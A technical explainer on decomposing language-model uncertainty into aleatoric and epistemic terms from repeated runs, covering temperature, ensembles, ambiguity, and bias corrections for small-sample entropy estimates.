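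**Vote shares within a trace.** With enough answers sampled from one trace, the share of yeses approaches the answer token's probability, so it has the same problems. It is useful when a service hides token probabilities but lets the user resume from a fixed trace. The user can't do this if the service also hides the reasoning. The share also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, a token probability of 60% produces yeses 64% of the time.

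Asking again after the same trace may not reproduce the run's original answer. *TrAC* (2026) gives an invented example where a trace reaches x − 2 = 8 and the model returns 8. When the researcher adds "The final answer is" after the trace, the model gives 10, which is correct. A careful procedure would therefore collect all M answers the same way and not mix them with the original one.

A model that knows about the bent coin can state its probability directly by replying "60%". Stated probabilities are available from any model, which makes them the most practical choice for many users, but they are coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that stated confidence is mostly a multiple of 5 between 80% and 100%.

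More recent models show the same pattern. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. A stated 100 adds nothing to the aleatoric term, although an error rate of 21% corresponds to 0.74 bits. Confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100.

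A model's stated number may also not be the probability of "yes", even when the prompt asks for it. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave models 300 yes/no questions from a prediction market and asked for an answer and a confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once. Only 40% of the questions resolved to yes, yet 65% of the model's answers were right, so it must have answered "no" to many questions while stating a number of 50 or more. It was apparently reporting confidence in its own answer, which also makes its poor calibration score in the paper hard to interpret.

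This mistake especially distorts the epistemic term. Suppose half the runs reply "yes, 90" and half reply "no, 90", each meaning 90% confidence in its own answer. The correct probabilities of "yes" are then 0.9 and 0.1, which give an epistemic term of 0.531 bits. Reading every reply as a 0.9 probability of "yes" makes that term zero. The aleatoric term is 0.469 bits either way, because entropy is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, so checking it would not reveal the error. Asking each run for both an answer and a probability of "yes" makes replies like "no, 90" easy to catch.

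Even a clearly defined probability may leave out information that affects the model's decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four model configurations for the probability of a diagnosis. In a separate conversation, they asked each one to diagnose the same patient or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decision added information about whether the patient was ill, which it would not have done if the stated probability had contained everything relevant that the model used. Including the decision reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5% or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, although some of those smaller averages could be due to chance.

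Another check is whether a model's probabilities are consistent. If it gives 60% for "yes" in one conversation and 50% for "no" in another, no single probability matches both replies. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses tests of this kind and also examines how models revise their probabilities when they get new evidence. In its experiments, models generally broke the rules of probability when updating without reasoning, but did far better when they could reason and run code. This favours asking for the number after the reasoning, as long as the model gives a probability of the event and not just an answer.

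Each run must report the distribution over the numbers the model could have stated, because a model that states 60% may have been almost as likely to state 70%. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) weight every number the model might give by its token probability, then use the weighted average as the forecast and the weighted standard deviation as its uncertainty. They set the temperature as low as possible, and repeated forecasts stayed within 1% of each other, so repetition alone would have shown almost none of this spread.

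The average also avoids the rounding. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed it digit by digit for Qwen3-32B on a test of whether film reviews were positive. The model stated only eight different confidence values, but the averages took 630. Over four data sets, the average from one call per item ranked the model's answers about as well as the mean of four sampled statements, with a quarter of the compute. Their method is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent.

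Averaging within a run also changes the split. Suppose that in every run the model states 60% with probability 0.5, 70% with probability 0.3 and 40% with probability 0.2. If each run reports one answer drawn with these probabilities, the expected aleatoric term is 0.944 bits. If each run reports the average, 59%, the term is 0.976 bits. With many runs the total is the same in both cases, so averaging moves 0.032 bits from the epistemic term to the aleatoric one.

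## When does disagreement between runs count as epistemic uncertainty?

If four runs of a chatbot report probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the epistemic term is 0.405 bits. The term is calculated from these numbers alone, so it would be the same if they were random guesses. Calling it epistemic uncertainty therefore requires a further claim about where the probabilities came from.

### The assumptions behind the label

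In Bayesian statistics, the label depends on three assumptions:

1. Each run draws a hypothesis about the world from the posterior, so better-supported hypotheses come up more often.
2. The draws are independent of each other.
3. The per-run probability p_k is the probability of "yes" if the hypothesis that run k drew is true.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and both biases are equally likely at the start. In a run that follows the assumptions, the model picks one of the two biases and outputs the corresponding chance of heads, 90% or 10%.

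| Evidence so far | Runs reporting 0.9 | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 50% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| One head | 90% | 0.680 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.211 bits |
| Two heads | 98.8% | 0.499 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.030 bits |

Both labels fit here because the aleatoric term stays at 0.469 bits, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the coin's bias, while the epistemic term falls as the tosses reveal that bias. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that the aleatoric term converges to the entropy of the true process if one of the hypotheses describes that process and the data eventually single it out.

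Independence is easy to achieve by sending the model separate requests, but the other two assumptions are harder to meet. If 90% of the runs picked the 0.9 bias before anyone had tossed the coin, the epistemic term would be 0.211 bits instead of 0.531, with no evidence to justify the difference. If all the runs instead considered both biases and reported the overall chance of heads, they would all report 0.5 and the epistemic term would be zero. Since 0.5 is the best possible forecast before any tosses, the split fails to measure the ignorance of a model that weighs the possibilities well within each run.

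### One set of weights

For a neural network, a hypothesis is usually one setting of the weights, but a deployed language model has only one setting. Lin and colleagues point out that if we treat this setting as the whole posterior, the mutual information between the answer and the weights is zero. All the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even when the model is uncertain only because it lacks a fact.

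Under this strict reading, the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the football match counts as aleatoric, including the 0.405 bits of disagreement between the runs.

This zero reflects a limit of the method, not the model's knowledge. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a posterior concentrated on one model can't express epistemic uncertainty, though the model may still have some. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations can distinguish inherently unanswerable questions from ones a larger model could answer. The activations therefore contain some information about this difference that the answer probabilities don't show.

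Anyone who wants a non-zero epistemic term has to vary something. With repeated sampling, that is the reasoning trace.

### A reasoning trace as a hypothesis

A trace often resembles a hypothesis. In one run on the football match, the reasoning is that the club struggled that season, and in another it is that the club thrived. Each run outputs the probability of a home win under its own account. If the model had the facts, its traces would presumably agree about them.

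*When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, makes a similar argument. A finished chain of reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the study looks for epistemic uncertainty in the chain itself. It interprets the chain's entropy as uncertainty about which line of reasoning is correct, and treats any entropy left in the answer as aleatoric.

Chain entropy also rises when a model splits its probability between two phrasings of the same thought. The epistemic term is better here because it counts only the differences between traces that change p_k. Neither measure detects a mistake that the model makes fluently in every run. In *When Thinking Hurts*, 11 of 34 false positives on one visual hallucination test and 14 of 129 on another had lower chain entropy than the median true positive.

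In *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) build on the theory that language models perform something like Bayesian inference. Under this theory, a model infers a hidden concept, such as the subject or the task, from worked examples in its prompt and uses that concept to make predictions. They call the Bayesian account "more of a hypothesis".

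Jayasekera and colleagues explain that if a model gave a series of examples the same probability in any order, de Finetti's theorem would guarantee that it predicts as though it were averaging over hypotheses. Language models often violate this condition. Even when they satisfy it, the hypotheses are only implicit, so nobody can draw one from the posterior.

Their method does not require sampling hypotheses. The model generates answers to related questions, the researchers add those answers to the prompt, and they measure the average entropy of the new predictions. The generated answers can provide no more information than the hypothesis would, so this average is an upper bound on the aleatoric term. Subtracting it from the total uncertainty gives a lower bound on the epistemic term.

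The proof assumes that the imagined answers affect the prediction only through the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is the model's weights, reasoning traces don't satisfy this assumption, because a "struggled" run and a "thrived" run use the same weights and still predict different results. So their disagreement isn't a lower bound on uncertainty about the weights.

A Bayesian's prediction is the average of its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by how much it believes each one. So if traces were hypotheses the model already held, each appearing as often as the model believed it, their mean prediction would also match the probability the model gives without reasoning. But reasoning often changes the answer, as it did in Welch and colleagues' tests on visual maths problems. This is evidence against treating traces as samples from a belief the model already held. It may be a harsh test, though,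 because reasoning can bring out knowledge that the model didn't use in its immediate answer.

### The effect of temperature

The stronger objection is that users can change how much the traces vary without changing what the model knows. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) sets out the standard formula. The model gives each possible token i a score l_i, and the software converts the scores to probabilities using the temperature T:

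probability of token i = e^(l_i/T) / Σ e^(l_j/T).

As T grows, all tokens become equally likely.

With two candidate words, the formula raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. In the football example, the model chose "struggled" 60% of the time and "thrived" 40% of the time. Suppose the temperature was 1, the model outputs 0.2 in runs with "struggled" and 0.9 in runs with "thrived", and nothing else varies.

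| Temperature | Runs with "struggled" | Mean prediction | Total uncertainty | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.722 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.32 | 0.899 bits | 0.219 bits |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.42 | 0.979 bits | 0.335 bits |
| 1 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.999 bits | 0.378 bits |
| 2 | 55% | 0.51 | 0.999 bits | 0.391 bits |

The model's knowledge of the 1931 season is the same in every row. A posterior depends on the evidence, not on the temperature, so at most one row can reflect it. A temperature of 1 is the natural candidate because it leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, but those probabilities may not match the strength of the evidence. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) treats choosing a temperature as, in effect, choosing a different language model.

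Temperature matters less when comparing questions sampled at the same setting. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) notes that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise unrelated to the model's uncertainty. The study sampled several answers after each reasoning step and measured their entropy. Solutions whose entropy fell at every step were right more often at all four temperatures tested, by 23.1 percentage points at 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. An entropy signal can therefore remain useful across temperatures even though a given number of bits does not correspond to a fixed amount of uncertainty.

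Researchers disagree about how to classify the randomness that sampling introduces. *TokUR* (2025) bases its epistemic term on variation in the model's weights. In its experiments with a small Llama model on maths problems, raising the temperature noticeably increased the aleatoric term but hardly changed the epistemic term. Ling and colleagues instead treat decoding settings, including temperature, as part of the model's configuration and therefore as a source of epistemic uncertainty. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) give decoding randomness its own category, separate from gaps in knowledge.

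### The choice of what to vary

The algebra alone doesn't determine whether disagreement between runs is epistemic. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any concave measure of uncertainty and any random variable W, total uncertainty equals the average uncertainty after learning W plus the disagreement between the predictions for different values of W. W can be a setting of the weights, a reasoning trace or the day of the week, and the disagreement means something different in each case.

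Comparing fine-tuned versions of the model is the choice closest to the Bayesian original. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) trained several versions of Mistral-7B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They treated the versions as approximate draws from a posterior, so disagreement between them is epistemic in the usual sense.

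The posterior here describes the uncertainty that the fine-tuning data didn't resolve. Every version starts from the same original weights, so they may all share a gap in knowledge from the earlier training. Balabanov and Linander also expect a model to have high aleatoric uncertainty about the square root of 123,456,789, because its architecture may be unable to compute the answer however much it is trained. Shorinwa and colleagues, by contrast, used a digit of the square root of 2 as an example of epistemic uncertainty.

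Taparia and colleagues compared three sources of disagreement by varying one at a time. For each question, they used five paraphrases, five LoRA versions trained from different random seeds, or five sampled answers from one model. They grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated the entropy across the groups as an uncertainty score. They then used AUROC to measure how well each score predicted mistakes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance level.

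| What varied, on trivia questions | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.705 | 0.761 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| Sampled answers | 0.731 | 0.636 |

The score that can best be called epistemic did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against ensembles in general, because the five versions were trained on the same data and may have been too alike. But the three scores clearly don't measure the same thing. On school maths problems, none of the three got above 0.6.

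**Example sets.** Many prompts include a few solved examples of the task. Ling and colleagues varied these examples and labelled the resulting disagreement aleatoric because they attributed it to the data in the prompt. They labelled the average entropy within each example set epistemic. They used the usual formula but reversed its labels.

One of their tests shows that the labels fit only loosely. They gave Llama 2 13B examples either from the right task, classifying emotions, or from an unrelated one, judging grammar. A measure of uncertainty due to the examples should detect the unrelated ones. But the term they call aleatoric did so with an AUROC of only 0.607, compared with 0.941 for the term they attribute to the model. They suggest that the aleatoric term is less sensitive to bad examples because examples already vary a great deal.

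### When disagreement is called aleatoric

Repeated runs can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks "Will it rain in Portland tomorrow?" without saying whether they mean Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine. Half of the runs assume Oregon and report a probability of 0.9, and half assume Maine and report 0.1. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, the average entropy is 0.469 bits and the disagreement is 0.531 bits. The usual labels classify the 0.531 bits as epistemic, although knowing more about the weather would not help the model determine which city the user meant.

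Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, make this kind of variation explicit. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, such as one for each Portland.
2. The model under test answers each version, and the researchers estimate a distribution of answers for each.
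3. The researchers apply the standard split, with versions of the question in place of runs.

Hou and colleagues call the disagreement aleatoric, because it comes from the ambiguity of the input, and call the remainder epistemic. For Portland this gives 0.531 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.469 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The formula and the numbers are the same as for repeated runs, but the labels are swapped.

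They are more cautious about the remainder than about the disagreement. The remainder estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that this differs from the traditional definition.

AmbigQA is a set of questions that human annotators marked as ambiguous or not. With clarifications written by GPT-4, the disagreement term separated the ambiguous questions from the clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of ordinary repeated answers. With the annotators' own clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so the quality of GPT-4's clarifications accounted for much of the remaining error.

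Hou and colleagues also tried varying the example sets, as a substitute for an ensemble that needs less compute. For this test they kept the usual interpretation, treating disagreement between example sets as epistemic and average entropy as aleatoric, whereas Ling and colleagues called the disagreement aleatoric. The average entropy was 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions, and using it to detect ambiguity gave an AUROC of 0.536. Hou and colleagues conclude that changing the examples doesn't produce anything like draws from a posterior over weights.

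| What varies | What the disagreement reflects | Label for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Different lines of reasoning, at a chosen temperature | Epistemic |
| Fine-tuned versions | What the fine-tuning data left open | Epistemic (Balabanov and Linander) |
| Example sets | Sensitivity to the examples in the prompt | Aleatoric (Ling and colleagues) or epistemic (Hou and colleagues, for comparison) |
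| Clarified questions | Ambiguity in the question | Aleatoric (Hou and colleagues) |

The disagreement term mixes several of these sources and can't separate them, because a trace can contain both a guess about the facts and a guess about what the user meant.

### A split into three terms

Vashurin and colleagues object to calling the remaining uncertainty epistemic. In the Portland example, suppose 90% and 10% are the best forecasts anyone could make for the two cities. After the user specifies the city, an average of 0.469 bits of uncertainty remains. Calling it epistemic would imply that the forecaster could be improved, when its forecasts are already the best possible. Vashurin and colleagues accept Hou and colleagues' labels only where the intended question completely determines the answer.

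Their alternative varies both the model and the interpretation of the question. Let p_(m,z) be the probability that model m gives to "yes" under interpretation z. Let p_m be that model's average over interpretations, and p̄ the average over everything. Then

h(p̄) = average of h(p_(m,z)) + average of D(p_(m,z)‖p_m) + average of D(p_m‖p̄).

The terms on the right are, in order, residual aleatoric uncertainty, specification uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty. The formula applies the two-part split twice, first to separate disagreement between models from the rest, then to separate disagreement between interpretations from what remains within each model.

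Suppose two models answer the Portland question, and the two cities are equally likely:

| | Oregon | Maine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The four forecasts average 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Their average entropy is 0.675 bits, which is the residual aleatoric term. Each model's average forecast over the two cities has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so specification uncertainty is 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296 bits. The remaining 0.029 bits are epistemic.

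Each term corresponds to an action. Asking the user a clarifying question would remove 0.296 bits on average, while settling the disagreement between the models would remove only 0.029. Vashurin and colleagues recommend abstaining when the residual term is too high, since neither clarification nor a better model reduces it. The ordinary split would combine the clarification and residual terms into 0.971 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, so it wouldn't show that asking a question could help.

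The answers alone can't provide this division, because a clear question about an even chance and an ambiguous question whose two readings have certain but opposite answers both give 50% "yes". Vashurin and colleagues therefore use GPT-5.6 Luna to write five possible clarifications of each question, and the result depends on how well those clarifications match what users mean.

They tested the terms on two data sets. CoQAR-U pairs 1,000 passages and questions with damaged copies that lack the key information, and the task is to pick out the damaged copies by their score. AmbigQA has 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 clear ones. The table compares the AUROC of the specification term with that of the ordinary split without clarifications. Two of the ensembles consist of fine-tuned versions of a single Gemma model, and the third combines four different models.

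| Ensemble | Data set | Specification term | Ordinary aleatoric term | Ordinary epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | CoQAR-U | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.600 |
| Gemma E4B | CoQAR-U | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.608 |
| Four models | CoQAR-U | 0.787 | 0.771 | 0.711 |
| Gemma E2B | AmbigQA | 0.658 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| Gemma E4B | AmbigQA | 0.668 | 0.486 | 0.535 |
| Four models | AmbigQA | 0.602 | 0.507 | 0.454 |

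The new specification term adds little on CoQAR-U, where the ordinary total for the four models reached 0.780 without any clarifications. Deleting the key information probably makes the models less certain in general, which any measure can detect. On AmbigQA, the ordinary terms perform close to chance, and the specification term is clearly better but still far from reliable. The models may be settling on one reading of an ambiguous question and answering it without showing uncertainty.

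"Residual aleatoric" is also an imperfect label. Most of the questions in these data sets have definite answers, so almost no real randomness should remain once the question is clear. Yet the residual term was often larger than the other two, and it predicted mistakes better than they did in five of the six tests. It probably included epistemic uncertainty that made each model's own answer uncertain, which the formula misses because it counts only disagreement between models as epistemic.

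### Reducible by what?

Many definitions avoid posteriors and call uncertainty epistemic if it is reducible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this definition doesn't work for a chatbot that can ask questions and look things up. The conversation so far limits how well the model can predict, so one can call the remaining uncertainty irreducible, but one can equally call it reducible because the chatbot could ask a follow-up question.

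Kirchhof and colleagues cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who argued that uncertainty in engineering models is epistemic as long as someone plans to gather more information, and becomes aleatoric when they stop. On this view, the labels describe which uncertainties a person intends to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues also found that published definitions conflict even outside conversation. For example, if a learner has ruled out every chance of "yes" except 0 and 1, its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible under definitions based on disagreement, but close to zero under definitions based on the number of hypotheses left.

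*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an example in which a prediction depends on a hidden fact with two equally likely values, and the usual training data contain no information about that fact. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however much of this data the learner collects, but a single observation from another source reveals the fact. The paper concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on both the uncertainty itself and the available ways of getting information. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that requires a different source.

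The football match requires a different source. Thousands of further runs would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

New measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. *JUCAL* (2026), which responds to Kirchhof and colleagues, defines it as the uncertainty that someone who knew the true probabilities for the given inputs would still face, and a new measurement changes those inputs. For example, a camera that tracked a coin's spin in the air might make the toss partly predictable, although it was pure chance to anyone without the camera. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still holds under this definition, but only once the inputs are specified.

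The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* recommends keeping the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for rough communication and then defining them precisely in each case. For repeated sampling, a useful definition would state the temperature, what varied between runs, and which action is supposed to reduce the disagreement.

A user can test the action by adding the information to the prompt and running the model again. If a match report moves all four runs to 0.98, the epistemic term falls from 0.405 bits to zero, which supports treating the disagreement as a lack of knowledge that a search can fix. If the user adds "Oregon" to the Portland question and every run gives 0.9, the disagreement came from ambiguity, and 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the rain remain. The test shows only that the information made the runs agree, which a convincing but false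 match report could also do.

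## How many runs are needed, and which way is the estimate biased?

The formula exactly splits the uncertainty of the runs sampled, but a user usually wants the split that an unlimited number of runs would give. With only a few runs, the epistemic term tends to be too low if each run reports its probability exactly, and is usually too high if the user has to estimate that probability from a few votes.

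### Exact probabilities from a few runs

If half of all possible runs for the untossed bent coin give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the true epistemic term is 0.531 bits. Two runs have a 50% chance of agreeing, in which case the estimate is zero. Otherwise it is 0.531 bits. The average estimate from two runs is therefore 0.266 bits, half the true value.

| Runs | Average epistemic term | Shortfall | Standard deviation |
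|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.266 bits | 50% | 0.266 bits |
| 5 | 0.432 bits | 19% | 0.132 bits |
| 10 | 0.483 bits | 9% | 0.066 bits |
| 20 | 0.508 bits | 4% | 0.033 bits |

The last column shows how much the estimate varies between sets of runs. This variation shrinks unusually fast here because every run has the same entropy and the entropy curve is flat at a probability of 0.5. Usually it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

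The aleatoric term has no bias. It is a plain average of h(p_k), so it is right on average for any number of runs. The shortfall comes from the total uncertainty. Write μ for the mean over all possible runs, and E for an average over all the sets of K runs that could have come up. Since p̄ is μ on average, the steps that earlier turned the divergences of the runs from their mean into a difference of entropies now give

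E[D(p̄‖μ)] = h(μ) − E[h(p̄)].

The right-hand side is the amount by which the estimated total falls short. It is a divergence, which is never negative, so the estimate is too low on average. Christensen and colleagues give the same exact gap for the epistemic term, since the aleatoric term adds no error.

When the runs lie close together, D(p̄‖μ) is about (p̄ − μ)²/(2μ(1 − μ)) nats. The mean of K independent runs has 1/K of the variance of a single run, so the gap is about

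(1/K) × Var(p_k)/(2μ(1 − μ)).

The second factor is the approximation Jain and Bates use for the epistemic term. With K runs, the estimate is therefore too low by about 1/K of the true epistemic term, or a fifth with five runs and a twentieth with twenty. The bent coin follows this rule closely even though its runs differ widely.

### The jackknife correction

The jackknife estimates the bias by leaving out one run at a time. If the bias is c/K with K runs, it is c/(K − 1) with one run fewer. Multiplying the first estimate by K and the second by K − 1 makes both biases equal to c, so subtracting one from the other removes them. Leaving out each run in turn doesn't change the average aleatoric term, so the correction affects only the total:

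corrected total = K h(p̄) − ((K − 1)/K) Σ h(p̄ without run k).

For the scattered set from earlier, with a mean prediction of 0.5, the calculation is:

| Run left out | Mean of the other four | Entropy of that mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.984 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.993 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.993 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.425 | 0.984 bits |

The entropies add up to 4.953 bits, so the corrected total is 5 × 1 − 0.8 × 4.953 = 1.038 bits. Subtracting the aleatoric term of 0.841 bits leaves a corrected epistemic term of 0.196 bits, up from 0.159.

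A yes/no question can't have more than 1 bit of uncertainty, so 1.038 bits can't be the true total. The jackknife is meant to make the estimate right on average over many sets of runs, not for each set. Suppose the true mean is 0.5, so the true total is 1 bit. Most sets of runs will have a mean slightly off 0.5 and an uncorrected total below 1 bit. For the corrected totals to average 1 bit, some must exceed 1 bit to offset any that fall below it. The scattered set has a mean of exactly 0.5, so its uncorrected total was already 1 bit, and the correction raised it above that maximum.

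Capping the total at 1 bit would bring the epistemic term back to 0.159 bits and undo the correction. It makes more sense to average the corrected values over many questions without capping them, and to put little weight on the value for any one question.

For the bent coin with five runs, the jackknife raises the average epistemic term from 0.432 to 0.539 bits, close to the true value of 0.531. Christensen and colleagues warn that the correction is less reliable when predictions are near 0 or 1. For four runs at 0.01 and one at 0.26, it raises the epistemic term from 0.097 to 0.142 bits, a 46% increase that depends almost entirely on the run at 0.26. They also note that no simple factor corrects entropy exactly, as K/(K − 1) does for variance.

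### Probabilities estimated from votes

Nested sampling, which estimates each p_k from m votes, creates a bias in the opposite direction.

Suppose that after a given trace, the model has a 0.9 probability of answering yes, and the user collects four votes. In 66% of cases, all four votes are yes and the estimated entropy is zero. On average, the estimate is 0.288 bits, far below the true entropy of 0.469 bits.

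The argument about p̄ and μ also applies to the votes within a trace. The share of yeses equals p on average, so the estimated entropy falls short on average by the expected divergence of that share from p. For a reasonable number of votes m, this is about the variance of the share, p(1 − p)/m, divided by 2p(1 − p), so p cancels and the shortfall is about 1/(2m) nats. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the general form, (S − 1)/(2m) for S possible answers. *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* credits the term to Miller, and adding it back is called the Miller–Madow correction.

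Now suppose K traces all have the same p, so that the true epistemic term is zero. The total uses all Km votes and falls short by only 1/(2Km) nats, while the aleatoric term falls short by 1/(2m). The difference appears as a false epistemic term:

1/(2m) − 1/(2Km) = (K − 1)/(2Km) nats.

Five traces with four votes each give 4/40 = 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits, of disagreement that doesn't exist.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives the same result in general form. For two variables with r and s possible values and n observations, the estimated mutual information is too high by about (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats. Here r is the number of traces, s is 2 and n is Km. In Bâ's insurance example, the true mutual information between a driver's age class and the severity of claims is 0.0097 nats, but the bias with 100 policyholders is 0.03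 nats, about three times as much.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they measured how much a neuron's response reveals about a stimulus. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that each stimulus has only a fraction of the trials, so chance differences between the responses make the stimuli look easier to tell apart than they are. Similarly, if one trace gives three yeses out of four and another gives one, they seem to disagree even if the probability of a yes is 0.5 for both.

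The formula for the false term is only a first approximation. For five identical traces with four votes each, it always gives 0.144 bits, but the exact average depends on p:

| Probability of "yes" after every trace | Average false epistemic term |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.182 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.140 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.023 bits |

Subtracting 0.144 bits therefore corrects too little at 0.5 and far too much at 0.99. If all twenty votes are yes, the uncorrected epistemic term is zero and the corrected one is −0.144 bits, even though it cannot be negative. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) proves a guarantee for the Miller–Madow correction, but the guarantee requires at least fifteen observations per possible answer, or thirty votes per trace for a yes/no question.

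*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows how badly the correction can fail outside that range. In small samples from neural networks, where the same pattern rarely came up twice, the correction gave mutual information estimates as low as −3.169 bits, which is obviously wrong because mutual information can't be negative. Some more elaborate corrections were also wrong there, but their errors were harder to notice because they gave plausible values close to the upper limit.

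### Checking for false disagreement

To estimate the false term directly, a user can shuffle all Km votes together, deal them into K groups of m, and compute the epistemic term for these groups. Any disagreement between the groups is then due to chance. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* used this method on recordings from brain cells. It averaged the values from 100 shuffles to estimate the bias, and counted a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded every shuffled value.

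The test can also be done with a formula. Bâ notes that if all the traces have the same p, 2n times the estimated mutual information in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, here with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With five traces and four votes each, the epistemic term has to exceed 0.34 bits before the usual 5% test rejects the hypothesis that the traces have the same p. The approximation is rough for so few votes, and shuffling doesn't rely on it.

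### Better entropy estimators

Statisticians have proposed many replacements for the plug-in estimate, but none can remove the bias entirely. The average value of any estimate based on m yes/no votes is a polynomial in p, and the entropy function is not, so the two can't match for every p.

Much recent work on language models concerns questions with many possible answers. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) grouped free-text answers by meaning and compared entropy estimates from 10 answers with a reference value from 100. The plug-in estimate was too low, largely because 10 answers miss some meanings. The paper's estimator allows for meanings that haven't appeared. On biomedical questions answered by Gemma 3 12B, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69.

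A yes/no question has only two answers, so the potential gain from a better estimator is smaller. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) tested eight estimators on samples of ten from 72 distributions with between 2 and 50 possible labels. When there were more labels than samples and all labels were equally likely, the paper's own method reduced the typical error from 1.39 to 0.49. With ten labels or fewer, the reduction was only from 0.33 to 0.25, and the paper suggests that the James–Stein estimator may be preferable in those cases. If every vote is the same, SENECA gives the same answer as the plug-in estimate.

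McCabe and Huang also used the estimators to detect wrong answers from language models. Five of the alternatives, including SENECA, did better than the plug-in estimate, but their AUROCs were all within about 0.00055 of each other. The choice among these five hardly matters for ranking questions by uncertainty, although it can matter for measuring that uncertainty in bits.

### Which bias dominates?

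| | Few runs, exact probabilities | Few votes per trace, identical traces |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | Too low by about 1/K of the epistemic term | Too low by about 1/(2Km) nats |
| Aleatoric term | Right on average | Too low by about 1/(2m) nats |
| Epistemic term | Too low by about 1/K of itself | Too high by about (K − 1)/(2Km) nats |

Nested sampling has both biases. When the traces lie fairly close together, the average error in the epistemic term is roughly

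(K − 1)/(2Km) − (true epistemic term)/K nats.

The estimate is too high when m is less than (K − 1) divided by twice the true epistemic term in nats. If the true term is 0.11 nats (0.159 bits), the estimate is too high below about 18 votes per trace with five traces, and below about 86 with twenty. Adding traces without increasing the votes per trace removes the downward bias but leaves an upward bias of nearly 1/(2m) nats.

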